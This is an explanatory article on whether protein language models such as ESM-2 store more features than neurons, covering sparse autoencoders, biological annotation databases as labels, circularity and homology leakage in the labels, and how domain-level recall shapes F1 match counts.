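# Using biological annotations to test whether a network represents more features than it has neurons

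## The claim being tested and the reasoning behind the test

A neural network turns each piece of its input into a list of numbers. According to the superposition hypothesis, a list of 320 numbers can represent far more than 320 separate properties of that input. If so, most properties have no number of their own, which makes the network's internal state harder to read. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because nobody has a complete list of the properties that a trained network represents.

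Biological annotations offer a partial test of whether a network represents more features than it has neurons. Some networks are trained on proteins, DNA or gene expression, and biologists keep public databases of what each gene or stretch of sequence does. Researchers can therefore compare how well single neurons and combinations of neurons track a recorded property. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) found that combinations did far better in a protein model, and they took the gap as evidence of superposition.

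### How a protein language model turns residues into vectors

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds. Each amino acid in the chain is called a *residue*. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one per residue, and a protein language model processes that string much as a text model processes a sentence, with each residue as a token.

ESM-2, a family of such models from Meta AI, learns by filling in blanks. Lin, the first author of the ESM-2 work, sets out the procedure in a doctoral thesis. For each training sequence the procedure picks 15% of the positions at random. At most of these a mask symbol replaces the amino acid (a tenth get a random amino acid instead, and another tenth keep the original). The network then has to assign probabilities to the possible amino acids at each picked position, and training minimises

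$$L = -\sum_{i \in B} \log p(a_i \mid a_{\setminus B})$$

where $B$ is the set of picked positions, $a_i$ is the true amino acid at position $i$, and $a_{\setminus B}$ is the rest of the sequence. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot.

The models range from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. Lin measures their performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of amino acids a model is still choosing between at each position. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing would score 20. At the same point in training, the smallest model scored 10.45 and the largest scored 6.37. Simon and Zou worked on the smallest, so their results describe a fairly weak protein model.

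ESM-2 trains on about 65 million distinct sequences and no annotations, so any biology it picks up has to come from patterns in the letters. Lin argues that it should pick some up because a protein's structure and function limit which mutations survive, so evolution leaves a record of both in the sequences. For example, a disulfide bond is a chemical link between two cysteines that may sit far apart in the chain. Evolution tends to preserve both cysteines, and a network that can tell from context where such a bond belongs will fill in a missing one more reliably. Simon and Zou point to evidence that protein models mostly store evolutionary statistics of this kind and have not learned the physics of folding. This matters little for the question of storage, because a network that recognises a zinc finger (a small metal-binding structure) from a memorised pattern still represents zinc fingers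 somehow.

ESM-2 is a transformer, a stack of layers that combine information from across the protein sequence. Each layer outputs one vector per residue, the *activation vector*, which depends on the other residues, so the same amino acid gets different vectors in different surroundings. The number of coordinates in the vector is its dimension, $d$, and protein researchers usually call each coordinate a *neuron*. The 8-million-parameter model has six layers and $d = 320$. The 650-million-parameter model, which *GAC-BiT-CNN* uses to predict a class of enzymes, has $d = 1280$.

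### More features than dimensions

The modern form of the superposition hypothesis comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They start from the assumption that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors. With $n$ features, the activation vector is then a weighted sum

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j w_j$$

where $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $z_j$ says how strongly the feature is present in the current input. To read a feature back, one takes the dot product of $x$ with its direction.

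This works perfectly if the directions have unit length and are all at right angles, because each dot product then picks up only one feature. But a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such directions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a follow-up to the toy models, notes that represented features can all be orthogonal up to this limit, but some must overlap beyond it. Overlap causes *interference*, which means that when one feature is active, the readouts for features that overlap with it also change.

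Three features in a plane show how a network could live with this. Place their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use an example to show that recovery can be exact for three features in two dimensions, at any strength. Each feature has a unit vector, and the dot product of any two is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. If only the first feature is active, with strength $t$, the three readouts are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into $t$, 0 and 0.

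The readout is less accurate when two features are active. If they are equally strong, it finds the right pair but halves both values, and if one is less than half as strong as the other, the weaker one disappears. The vector still contains the information, though. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) lets the three directions stand for red, green and blue, and notes that every mixture of at most two of them lands on its own point in the plane, so a better decoder could recover it. No decoder can recover a mixture of all three, because other mixtures land on the same point. For example, a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3), and an equal mixture of all three lands on zero, the same point as no colour at all.

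So the scheme depends on features being *sparse*, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. If each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, about 3% of inputs have exactly one active and only about 0.03% have more than one. If each is active on half of all inputs, two or more are active on half of them, and the code is close to useless. Protein features look sparse. An enzyme's active site takes up a few residues, and most types of domain (a section of the chain that forms a structural or functional unit) occur in a small share of proteins.

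Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such arrangements without anyone building them in. Their toy network compresses $n$ feature values $z$ into a smaller number of dimensions and tries to restore them:

$$\hat{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W z + b)$$

Here the columns of $W$ are the feature directions and $b$ is a set of learned offsets, which can cut off small amounts of interference when negative. In one experiment the network had 20 features of decreasing importance and 5 dimensions. When the features were dense, it represented the most important ones in orthogonal directions and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features sparser, it began to store extra ones in overlapping directions. A version without the ReLU never did this, because in a linear model the interference always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature.

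Elhage and colleagues showed directly that a network can represent more features than it has neurons, but they used synthetic data. They had to invent the features because no ground truth exists for the features of a real network, and they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Mixed neurons without superposition

Researchers first became interested in superposition because of *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Superposition would explain them, because if features outnumber neurons, some neurons have to help represent more than one feature. But polysemantic neurons can also appear without superposition. For the biological test, the distinction between polysemanticity and superposition matters most.

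Take two features in two dimensions, with strengths $z_1$ and $z_2$. Give each its own axis, and neuron 1 equals $z_1$ while neuron 2 equals $z_2$. Now turn both directions by 45 degrees. The neurons become

$$\text{neuron 1} = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \text{neuron 2} = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both neurons now respond to both features. If the features stood for two biological concepts that were equally common and rarely found together, about half of neuron 2's positive responses would come from the wrong concept, whichever one a researcher was looking for. Yet the directions are still at right angles, the features don't interfere with each other, and the sum and difference of the two neurons (each divided by $\sqrt{2}$) equal $z_1$ and $z_2$ exactly. There are two features in two dimensions, but they lie along directions other than the neuron axes. This is called *basis misalignment*.

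Shi and colleagues define superposition in a way that excludes this case. Their definition, taken from earlier work, requires that feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Rotating all the directions together leaves the angles between them unchanged, so it cannot create or remove superposition. Overlap alone does not show that there are more features than dimensions, since two features can overlap even in a 320-dimensional space, which has room to keep them separate. Shi and colleagues therefore separately measure the number of recoverable features per dimension. A value above 1 corresponds to the definition of Elhage and colleagues, for whom superposition "simply means that there are more features than dimensions".

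Whether to expect features to be misaligned with neurons depends on which vectors one looks at. In some parts of a network, a ReLU or similar function acts on each coordinate separately, which distinguishes the coordinate axes from other directions and may encourage features to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues normally reserve the word "neuron" for these coordinates. Protein researchers mostly use it for coordinates of the *residual stream*, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) remark in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that there is little reason to expect features to align with the residual stream's axes. Some mismatch between residual-stream neurons and biological concepts would therefore be unsurprising even in a network with plenty of spare dimensions.

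The protein literature tends to conflate superposition with polysemanticity. Simon and Zou describe superposition as the same neurons encoding several unrelated concepts, which is polysemanticity. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, describes superposition the same way when it reports their work. By that definition, the rotated pair of features would count as superposition.

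### Sparse autoencoders

To compare neurons with feature directions, a researcher first needs candidate directions. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues, the encoder, the decoder and the training loss are

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Vx + b)$$

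$$\hat{x} = V^\top c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k v_k$$

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $x$ is the activation vector of one token (for a protein model, one residue), with $d$ coordinates.
- $V$ is a learned matrix with $K$ rows and $d$ columns. Its row $v_k$ has length 1 and is the direction of *dictionary feature* $k$.
- $K$ is the dictionary width, which the researcher chooses before training.
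- $b$ is a learned vector of $K$ offsets (separate from the toy model's $b$).
- $c$ holds the $K$ activation values, where $c_k$ says how strongly dictionary feature $k$ is present.
- $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$.
- $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss weighs sparsity against accuracy.

The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute values in $c$. It pushes most of them to zero, so each vector becomes a sum of a few dictionary features. The rows have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the second term by shrinking $c$ and lengthening the rows to compensate.

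Like the readout in the toy model, the encoder takes a dot product with each direction, adds an offset and applies a ReLU. If activation vectors are sparse sums of unknown directions, we can hope that the SAE learns a dictionary feature close to each one. Simon and Zou use a variant whose decoder includes a bias term. They trained SAEs for each of the six layers, on residues from 5 million proteins, with $K = 10{,}240$ and $d = 320$, a ratio of 32. Cunningham and colleagues used a ratio of 2 for their main comparison with other methods. Researchers choose the dictionary's width, so the width alone doesn't show how many underlying features the network has.

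### Labels that exist before anyone looks inside the model

An SAE produces thousands of unlabeled directions, and in text models it is hard to find out what they represent. Cunningham and colleagues showed a language model samples of text on which a dictionary feature was active, had it write a description, and then had it predict the feature's activity on other samples from the description alone. The feature's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. One feature was described as "legal terms and court case references" and scored 0.19. That score is hard to interpret because the feature may be muddled or the description may be poor. The language model also wrote the description to fit the feature after seeing where it was active.

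Proteins allow a cleaner procedure. Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of the UniProt protein database, labels individual residues, for instance as belonging to a protein kinase domain or taking part in a disulfide bond. Neither ESM-2 nor the SAE was trained on these labels, so neither was trained to produce a match between a unit and a label. The list of concepts is also the same for every unit, so a researcher can score neurons and dictionary features by the same rule and count how many pass. Ordinary text has few labels this fine-grained, although Simon and Zou mention chess and Othello, where earlier researchers matched dictionary features to known board states.

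The labels cover only what biologists chose to record, which may differ from what the network represents. They can show that a direction tracks disulfide bonds, but they don't provide a complete list of the underlying features, which Elhage and colleagues had for their synthetic data.

### The argument in four steps

With these pieces in place, the inference from annotations to superposition runs as follows.

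1. Few neurons match any concept in the database.
2. Many dictionary features, learned from the same activation vectors, do match concepts, and together they cover more of the database.
3. So the network does not store these concepts one per neuron.
4. So the network represents more features than it has neurons.

Simon and Zou found at most 46 matching neurons in a layer but as many as 2,548 matching dictionary features, and they call the difference "strong evidence for information storage in superposition". Steps 1 and 2 are measurements, and step 3 follows from them fairly directly if the comparison treats neurons and dictionary features alike. Step 4 is a claim about a number, so it requires a count of distinct underlying features to compare with $d$, which the first three steps do not provide.

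## Choosing a database and turning it into labels

Steps 1 and 2 of the argument involve counting matches against a list of recorded concepts, so the result depends on the list. Databases differ in what they label, which may be residues, whole proteins or genes, and in where the labels come from. Many labels come from software that recognises patterns in sequences. A protein language model learns such patterns too, so it can agree with a label even where the label is wrong about the biology.

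### What each database labels

Swiss-Prot is the usual choice for protein models because its labels apply to specific residues. UniProt (2026) lists 576,073 proteins in the November 2026 release, with about 5.9 million annotations of sites and regions, or about ten per protein. The annotations include 1,332,180 binding sites, 222,451 domains, 181,831 active sites and 142,656 disulfide bonds. Residue-level labels let a researcher distinguish a unit that fires on the few catalytic residues of a kinase from one that fires all along the chain, which a label on the whole protein can't do.

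InterPro reaches far more proteins. It combines 13 member databases, including Pfam, a collection of protein families and domains. The members supply *signatures*, models that recognise a family, domain or site from the sequence, and InterPro merges signatures for the same thing into one entry. According to EMBL-EBI's *InterPro 96.0 released*, that version had over 40,000 entries and covered 81.7% of UniProt's protein database as of late 2023. Version 109.0 added 2,835 entries in June 2026, and EMBL-EBI's *Release notes* (2026) list 2,518 new Pfam models. This reach matters because Swiss-Prot contains none of the about 203 million unreviewed proteins in UniProt's January 2026 release.

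A signature matches a particular stretch of the chain, so InterPro can label either residues or whole proteins. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) tried both on dictionary features from ESM-2 8M. A protein-level label predicts only whether a dictionary feature fires somewhere in the protein. At that level, shuffled data reached a median F1 of about 0.5 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with recall). The dictionary features typically fire on about 1% of a protein's residues, so chance agreement on the exact residues is much rarer. The same F1 can therefore be strong evidence at the residue level but almost none at the protein level.

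The Gene Ontology is a hierarchy of terms for what a gene's product does, which process it takes part in and where in the cell it works. Gene Ontology's release notice *Important* (2026) lists 38,263 terms and 14,736,040 annotations for about 1.75 million gene products in 171 species. The labels apply to the whole product, so a match can show that a unit separates transporters from other proteins, for example, but not which residues it responds to. A protein with a specific term also has all the more general terms above it, so one unit can match several terms at once.

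For DNA models, the usual source is JASPAR, which describes the short sequences that transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on and off) bind to. Each JASPAR profile records how often each nucleotide occurs at each position in a set of observed binding sites. The core collection has 2,633 profiles (Perez, 2026, *JASPAR 2026 tracks for 8 assemblies*), of which 306 are new (*JASPAR 2026*, 2026). Software scans a genome with the profiles and marks every stretch that fits. Guan, He and Zhang (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, took the marked sites on human chromosome 14, filtered out the less reliable ones and turned the rest into a yes/no label for each nucleotide. A unit that matches such a label follows the sequence pattern, but a protein may not bind there in a living cell.

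KEGG and Reactome group genes into pathways, so they suit models trained on gene expression, where each token is often a gene. In June 2026, KEGG's *Current Statistics* (2026) listed 586 pathway maps and 28,277 groups of genes with equivalent functions, in a collection of 66 million genes. Reactome concentrates on human biology. In October 2021 it had 2,546 pathways and entries for 10,726 human genes, about half of all human protein-coding genes. Reactome is updated every quarter, and version 96 came out in April 2026 (Wright and Weiser, 2026, *Reactome Download Directory*).

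A gene's pathway label is the same in every cell, so a unit could match it by responding to the identities of the pathway's genes, without representing whether the pathway is active. Residue labels don't have this weakness. The same amino acid may or may not belong to an active site, depending on the protein around it, so a unit needs context to match the label.

### The InterPLM label set, step by step

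Simon and Zou built their labels from Swiss-Prot as follows.

1. They drew 50,000 proteins at random, all shorter than 1,024 residues.
2. They turned each annotation into a yes/no label for every residue. The domain field became one concept per named domain, while disulfide bonds became a single concept. If an annotation covered several residues, they also recorded which residues formed one region, because their scoring needs it.
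3. They put 25,000 proteins into a validation set and 25,000 into a test set. The validation set served to find promising unit-concept pairs and the test set to check them. A fifth of the validation set also served to choose among the 20 SAEs they had trained for each layer.
4. They kept a concept if the validation set contained more than 10 separate regions or more than 1,500 residues with that label.

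This left 433 concepts, but the cut-offs are low. For a concept with 11 regions, finding or missing one region changes the share found by nine percentage points. A concept can also qualify through the 1,500-residue rule with only four copies of a 400-residue domain, and those copies may all come from closely related proteins.

The concepts come from 17 of the 36 annotation types that Swiss-Prot now has. They cover active and binding sites, disulfide bonds, helices, strands and turns, coiled coils, chemical modifications, targeting signals, domains, motifs, zinc fingers, regions with unusual composition and other regions of interest. Simon and Zou left out five fields that label residues: transmembrane regions, intramembrane regions, DNA-binding regions, repeats and non-standard amino acids. They also left out the fields that describe a whole protein, such as its family, enzyme class, catalytic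 activity and Gene Ontology terms. They did not use the omitted fields in the match counts, but gave them to a language model that wrote descriptions of dictionary features.

Leaving out transmembrane regions could matter. Swiss-Prot has 386,607 of them, more than it has domains. They consist mostly of water-repelling amino acids, a fairly simple pattern that a single neuron could perhaps detect. The InterPLM count would leave out such a match whether it came from a neuron or a dictionary feature, so the omission doesn't clearly favour either.

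The list also splits some concepts that a biologist would count as one. Swiss-Prot numbers the copies of a repeated domain along the chain, so "CBS 1" and "CBS 2" became separate concepts, as did the first and second LIM zinc-binding domains. A unit that responds to CBS domains wherever they occur will fire on both copies. In proteins with two copies, half of its correct detections count as errors under either label.

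In November 2026, Lu, Bau and Jin published *RumiFold*, which uses a much larger label set. They trained a general-purpose language model to predict protein structures, then trained SAEs on the vectors it computes for each residue. They labelled the dictionary features using 100,000 proteins and two sets of concepts. The 562 residue-level concepts cover types of site, the molecules that bind there, chemical modifications and secondary structure. The 8,714 protein-level concepts cover families, domains, Gene Ontology terms and enzyme classes. Both research groups treat a missing annotation as a negative label.

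Together that makes 9,276 concepts, over twenty times as many as in InterPLM, but 94% of them apply to whole proteins. Domains, which make up much of the InterPLM list, are among the protein-level concepts here. Because the two lists count different things, the numbers of matched concepts in the two studies can't be compared directly.

### Where the labels come from

A label may come from an experiment on the protein itself, a curator's judgement that the protein resembles one already studied, or an automatic rule that applies whenever a sequence fits a pattern. Swiss-Prot contains all three kinds. Curators review its entries, but a reviewed label may still be inferred rather than measured in that protein.

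The release statistics give a rough idea of how common inference is. UniProt has direct evidence that the protein exists for only 21.2% of Swiss-Prot entries, and it infers existence from related proteins for 66.9%. These figures don't measure how the labels were obtained, but if nobody has detected a protein, probably nobody has tested its active site, so most labels on such entries must come from relatives or from the sequence. Swiss-Prot also records active sites for 108,030 proteins but mutation experiments for only 22,208, so most of those active sites can't rest on a recorded mutation experiment in the same protein, though some may rest on a solved structure.

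Annotation outside Swiss-Prot is more automated. According to the International Society for Biocuration's *Biocuration Insights*, UniProt combines expert annotation with automatic rule sets and ProtNLM, a language model that names protein functions. InterPro (2024) trained Pfam-N, a neural extension of Pfam, on the signatures of all its member databases. The Gene Ontology labels on most proteins are also several steps removed from an experiment. A signature matches a protein's sequence, the match assigns the protein to an InterPro entry, and the protein receives the Gene Ontology terms attached to that entry. EMBL-EBI reported that this procedure had predicted terms for over 145 million proteins by InterPro version 96.0.

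JASPAR makes the resulting circularity easy to see, because the rule is a short formula. For a stretch of DNA with nucleotides $x_1, \dots, x_m$, the standard score is

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log_2 \frac{p_i(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $p_i(x_i)$ is how often nucleotide $x_i$ occurs at position $i$ of the profile and $q(x_i)$ is how often it occurs in DNA generally. If a nucleotide has a frequency of 0.9 at some position and 0.25 in general, finding it there adds about 1.8 to the score. If its frequency at that position is 0.02, finding it there subtracts about 3.6. The software marks the stretch as a binding site when $S$ passes a cut-off. Nothing enters the calculation except the letters, so a network that has learned these frequencies can reproduce the label without any information about what happens in a cell.

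Many protein signatures work in much the same way. For example, according to InterPro, its member database CATH-Gene3D, which classifies domains, maps them onto sequences with hidden Markov models. Such a model records how often each amino acid occurs at each position of a family, and allows for insertions and deletions. When ESM-2 fills in a masked position in a protein from a large family, a good prediction will be close to the family's frequencies at that position. ESM-2 therefore learns something very close to the information used to write the rule.

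Suppose that 100 proteins fit the signature of some enzyme, but 20 of them have lost the enzyme's activity through a change that the signature doesn't pick up. The rule labels all 100, so 20 of the labels are wrong about the biology. Because the test measures agreement with the labels, a unit that follows the sequence pattern gets a perfect score, while a unit that follows the actual activity scores lower because the 20 inactive proteins are counted as misses.

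This badly weakens a claim that the network has learned how an enzyme works. It weakens the claim that concepts are not stored one per neuron less, since the network has to store memorised patterns somehow too. Selection bias remains a problem because automatic rules exist mainly for concepts with a clear signature in the sequence. A list built from these rules over-represents such concepts, so the results may not carry over to properties that are harder to express as rules.

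*Evidence codes* help to sort this out. Each Gene Ontology annotation has a code for its basis, such as IDA for a direct assay, IMP for the effect of a mutation, ISS for sequence or structural similarity and IEA for an electronic annotation that no curator has checked individually. Researchers often drop the IEA annotations. In Bader Lab's *Gene Set Statistics for Release July_02_2026* (2026), doing so shortens the list of concepts for human genes by about 4%, from 22,251 gene sets to 21,256. The loss of individual annotations may well be larger, since a set can lose many of its genes and still exist. Human genes are also unusually well studied, so the figure may not hold for other species.

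Dropping IEA alone doesn't remove the circularity, because ISS annotations are also based on similarity, even though a curator has looked at them. A strict test would keep only the experimental codes. Swiss-Prot also attaches evidence tags to individual site and region annotations, so a researcher could filter residue labels the same way, although Simon and Zou's recipe doesn't include this step.

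Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, show both the appeal and the drawback of experimental labels. They tested dictionary features against short motifs from the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database, counting only experimentally confirmed regions. The database had only about 350 motifs in 2025, and they used the 270 with at least 20 confirmed residues because, with 40,960 dictionary features, some would match a smaller motif by chance. Even so, one of their main examples is based on only 12 proteins.

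Another option is to compute labels from a protein's shape. Setlur and colleagues described the backbone around each residue by its curvature, torsion and contacts, and tested whether these predict where a dictionary feature fires. Such labels don't use family signatures, so they are less circular than signature matches. They still depend on sequence, because AlphaFold predicts the shapes from sequences.

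### Related proteins on both sides of a split

A held-out test set should show whether a match between a feature and a concept was luck. With 10,240 dictionary features and 433 concepts, there are about 4.4 million pairs per layer, so some will match well on the validation set by chance. Most of those matches won't repeat on new proteins. This check works only if the test proteins differ enough from the validation proteins, which a random split doesn't ensure.

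Proteins with a common ancestor, called *homologues*, have similar sequences, and Swiss-Prot contains many of them. It lists more than a dozen strains of the bacterium *E. coli* separately, so the same enzyme can appear many times with nearly identical sequences. If each of a family's $k$ members in the sample goes to either half at random, the chance that they all land in the same half is $2^{1-k}$, or 1 in 512 for a family of ten. Nearly every large family therefore has members in both halves.

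For a unit that responds to one family, the test set then repeats much of the validation set. Suppose a concept occurs mostly in one large family, and a dictionary feature fires on a conserved residue of that family inside the labelled region. The feature will pass as a match for the concept on both sets. Yet it may not respond to the same domain in more distant proteins, so calling it a "detector of this domain" would overstate what it detects. This overlap probably helps dictionary features more than neurons, since a wide dictionary has room for many narrow family detectors. Lu and colleagues found that most of their labelled dictionary features were of this kind, firing on a few residues of each member of a family or domain.

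Tests of RumiFold on protein function show how much related proteins in the training set can raise a score. On a benchmark for predicting Gene Ontology terms, only 181 of 3,726 test proteins had less than 30% sequence identity (the share of aligned positions with the same amino acid) to every training protein. RumiFold scored 0.683 over all test proteins but 0.508 over those below 50% identity. On another benchmark, which asks for a short description of a protein, copying the answer for the most similar training protein scored 67.3, slightly above RumiFold's 66.2. Below 30% identity, copying fell to 42.5 and RumiFold to 45.9. These models were trained on the labels and the SAEs in the superposition test are not, so the inflation there should be smaller, but a random split alone can't show how much smaller.

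The remedy is to group similar proteins before splitting the data. A program such as MMseqs2 compares the sequences and clusters proteins whose sequence identity is above a chosen threshold, often 30%. Lu and colleagues did this with the data they used to train RumiFold to predict function. They kept each cluster on one side of the split, then removed 7,141 validation and test proteins that still resembled a training protein. The second step is necessary because the program builds each cluster around a representative, so proteins in different clusters can still be similar.

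Setlur and colleagues clustered all of Swiss-Prot at 30% identity and took at most one protein from each cluster for their sample of 50,000. This limits overlap. It also stops large families from dominating the scores, since in a random sample a family with 200 members has 200 times the weight of a family with one.

When sequences are split by cluster, a concept confined to one family, such as the large ATPase domain of the DNA-repair protein RuvB, may fall entirely on one side of the split, leaving no examples to check it on. The remaining concepts must occur in dissimilar sequences, which makes a match more informative but leaves fewer concepts to test.

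The grouping can also miss shared parts. Setlur and colleagues grouped two proteins only if the similar stretch covered at least 80% of both. Two proteins of 1,000 residues that share a nearly identical kinase domain of 250 residues overlap by only 25%, so they fall into different clusters, and the same domain can still appear on both sides of the split. For domain concepts, a stricter split would cluster the domain sequences themselves.

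## Scoring a match when feature and concept differ in scale

For any unit and concept, each residue now has an activation and a yes/no label. A score has to reduce millions of these pairs to one number for how well the unit tracks the concept. But units and labels often cover very different numbers of residues. For example, a domain label can cover 200 residues in a row, while a dictionary feature fires on only two of them. This is a perfect match under some scoring rules and an almost complete miss under others, so the counts in steps 1 and 2 of the argument depend on the rule.

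### From activations to F1

Simon and Zou score every unit against every concept as follows.

1. They divide each dictionary feature's activations by its largest activation across 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins, so that all features run from 0 to 1. (Neurons also take negative values and needed a slightly different rescaling.)
2. They turn the scaled activations into on/off values at five thresholds: 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8.
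3. At each threshold they compute precision and recall, and combine the two into F1.
4. For each pair of unit and concept, they keep the threshold with the highest F1 on the validation proteins.
5. They score the promising pairs again on the test proteins.

*Precision* is the share of the unit's "on" residues that carry the label. *Recall* normally means the share of labelled residues on which the unit is on. F1 is their harmonic mean:

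$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the smaller of the two, so perfect precision can't make up for very low recall. A unit and a concept count as a match if F1 is above 0.5 on both the validation and the test proteins. A unit with a recall of 1 can pass even if almost two thirds of the residues where it fires lie outside the concept, because it only needs a precision just above one third.

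Step 5 guards against lucky matches. Choosing among five thresholds makes these more likely because it raises the number of F1 values per layer from 4.4 million to about 22 million. Simon and Zou therefore select the unit with the highest F1 for each concept on the validation proteins and report its F1 on the test proteins. They also report how many unit-concept pairs have an F1 above 0.5 on both sets.

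Dividing by the maximum makes the thresholds sensitive to outliers. If a dictionary feature reaches 10 in one odd protein and about 2 everywhere else, its usual scaled activation is 0.2, which passes only the two lowest thresholds. The choice of threshold can also change what a feature appears to detect. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) examines 17 dictionary features from the structure-prediction model Boltz-1, each of which prefers one amino acid. Seven were graded, firing strongly in some surroundings and weakly on many other copies of the same amino acid. The other ten each covered at most 18% of the copies of their amino acid, even after the researchers halved the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3. A graded feature can match a narrow concept at a high threshold and a broad one at a low threshold. Both matches would count under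 Simon and Zou's method, because they choose the threshold separately for each pair of feature and concept.

### Counting recall by domain

Simon and Zou changed the usual definition of recall because of dictionary features like f/7653. It fires on two conserved positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, which belongs to a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. The test set contained 45 of these domains. The feature fired on both positions in every one of them and nowhere else, so its precision was 1.0. But two residues are a tiny part of a domain that is nearly 200 residues long, so its recall was only 0.011, and

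$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1.0 \times 0.011}{1.0 + 0.011} \approx 0.02$$

By this score f/7653 is useless as a detector of tyrosine recombinases, although it finds all of them without a single error. Simon and Zou therefore replaced residue recall with *domain-level recall*:

$$\text{domain-level recall} = \frac{\text{annotated regions in which the unit fires at least once}}{\text{all annotated regions}}$$

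Precision is still calculated per residue. The feature's recall becomes 45 out of 45, and its F1 rises from 0.02 to 1.0. The two kinds of recall are the same for labels that cover a single residue, such as most active sites, so the change affects only longer labels.

Researchers who detect anomalies in time series had the same problem, since a fault may last for hours while an alarm goes off for a minute. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) proposes the same solution, called composite F1, which counts precision by time point and recall by event. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) points out that if both were counted by event, a detector that raised the alarm at every moment would score perfectly, because its single continuous alarm would overlap a real event. Counting precision by time point, or by residue, prevents this.

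Composite F1 suits monitoring because an operator needs only one alarm per fault. Whether it suits proteins depends on what a match is supposed to show. One reliable hit per domain is good evidence that the network can distinguish tyrosine recombinases from other proteins, but much weaker evidence that the direction f/7653 represents the whole domain, since it may represent something about those two positions.

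### What the domain rule favours

Once a unit has fired in a domain, firing on more of that domain's residues can improve its score only by raising precision. If precision is already 1, a unit that fires on one residue per domain scores the same as one that fires on the whole domain. This favours units that fire rarely and precisely, and can reverse the ranking of two units.

In a hypothetical example, a domain occurs in ten copies, each 100 residues long. At a low threshold, a neuron fires on 80 residues in each of nine copies and on 480 residues elsewhere. At a high threshold, it fires on 10 residues in each of the same nine copies and on 10 elsewhere. A dictionary feature fires on two residues in each of the ten copies and on two elsewhere.

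| Unit | Precision | Residue recall | F1 with residue recall | Domain-level recall | F1 with domain-level recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron, low threshold | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Neuron, high threshold | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Dictionary feature | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

With residue recall, the neuron scores 0.65 and the dictionary feature 0.04. With domain-level recall, the feature scores higher, at 0.95 to the neuron's 0.90. The neuron's best threshold also changes. Raising the threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall, whereas domain-level recall doesn't fall as long as at least one residue in each domain stays above the threshold.

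The domain rule also helps the neuron, though less. If all copies of a domain have the same length, domain-level recall is never lower than residue recall. If the lengths vary, it can be lower when a unit covers the long copies and misses the short ones. The rule therefore can't explain why so few neurons match any concept. If a neuron fires in nearly every copy of a domain and still fails to match it, about two thirds or more of its firing must lie outside the labelled regions. Step 1 of the argument becomes more convincing, because the neurons failed a lenient test. Step 2 becomes harder to interpret, because many of the dictionary features that pass may be detecting something much smaller than the concept they match.

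For long labels, recall is so easy to get that the score depends almost entirely on precision. A unit that fired at random on 1% of residues would fire at least once in about 84% of domains that are 180 residues long. Its precision would equal the concept's share of all residues, so it would still fail on any rare concept. But a unit that responds to a protein family in any way has a good chance of matching that family's domain, because firing at any position in the domain counts as correct. To match a short motif, it has to fire on the right few residues.

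*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) used the same score on a larger ESM-2 model, with 476 concepts. One of its SAEs matched 193 of 256 domains but only 6 of 37 short motifs. Some of that difference probably comes from the scoring rule, but motifs may also be harder for the network to recognise. It is difficult to separate the two explanations without rescoring the same units with residue recall.

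### Units finer than their label

Many dictionary features seem to be finer than the labels they match. Simon and Zou grouped features with similar directions and examined three that respond to the binding site of protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. One fires on a helix and strand just before the catalytic loop, and the others fire on separate spots near the loop. Each feature's activation stays above 0.8 on the proteins that activate the others most strongly, so the three appear to recognise the same kinases but mark different parts of them. A unit that fired on just one of these spots in every kinase would get full recall for "protein kinase domain".

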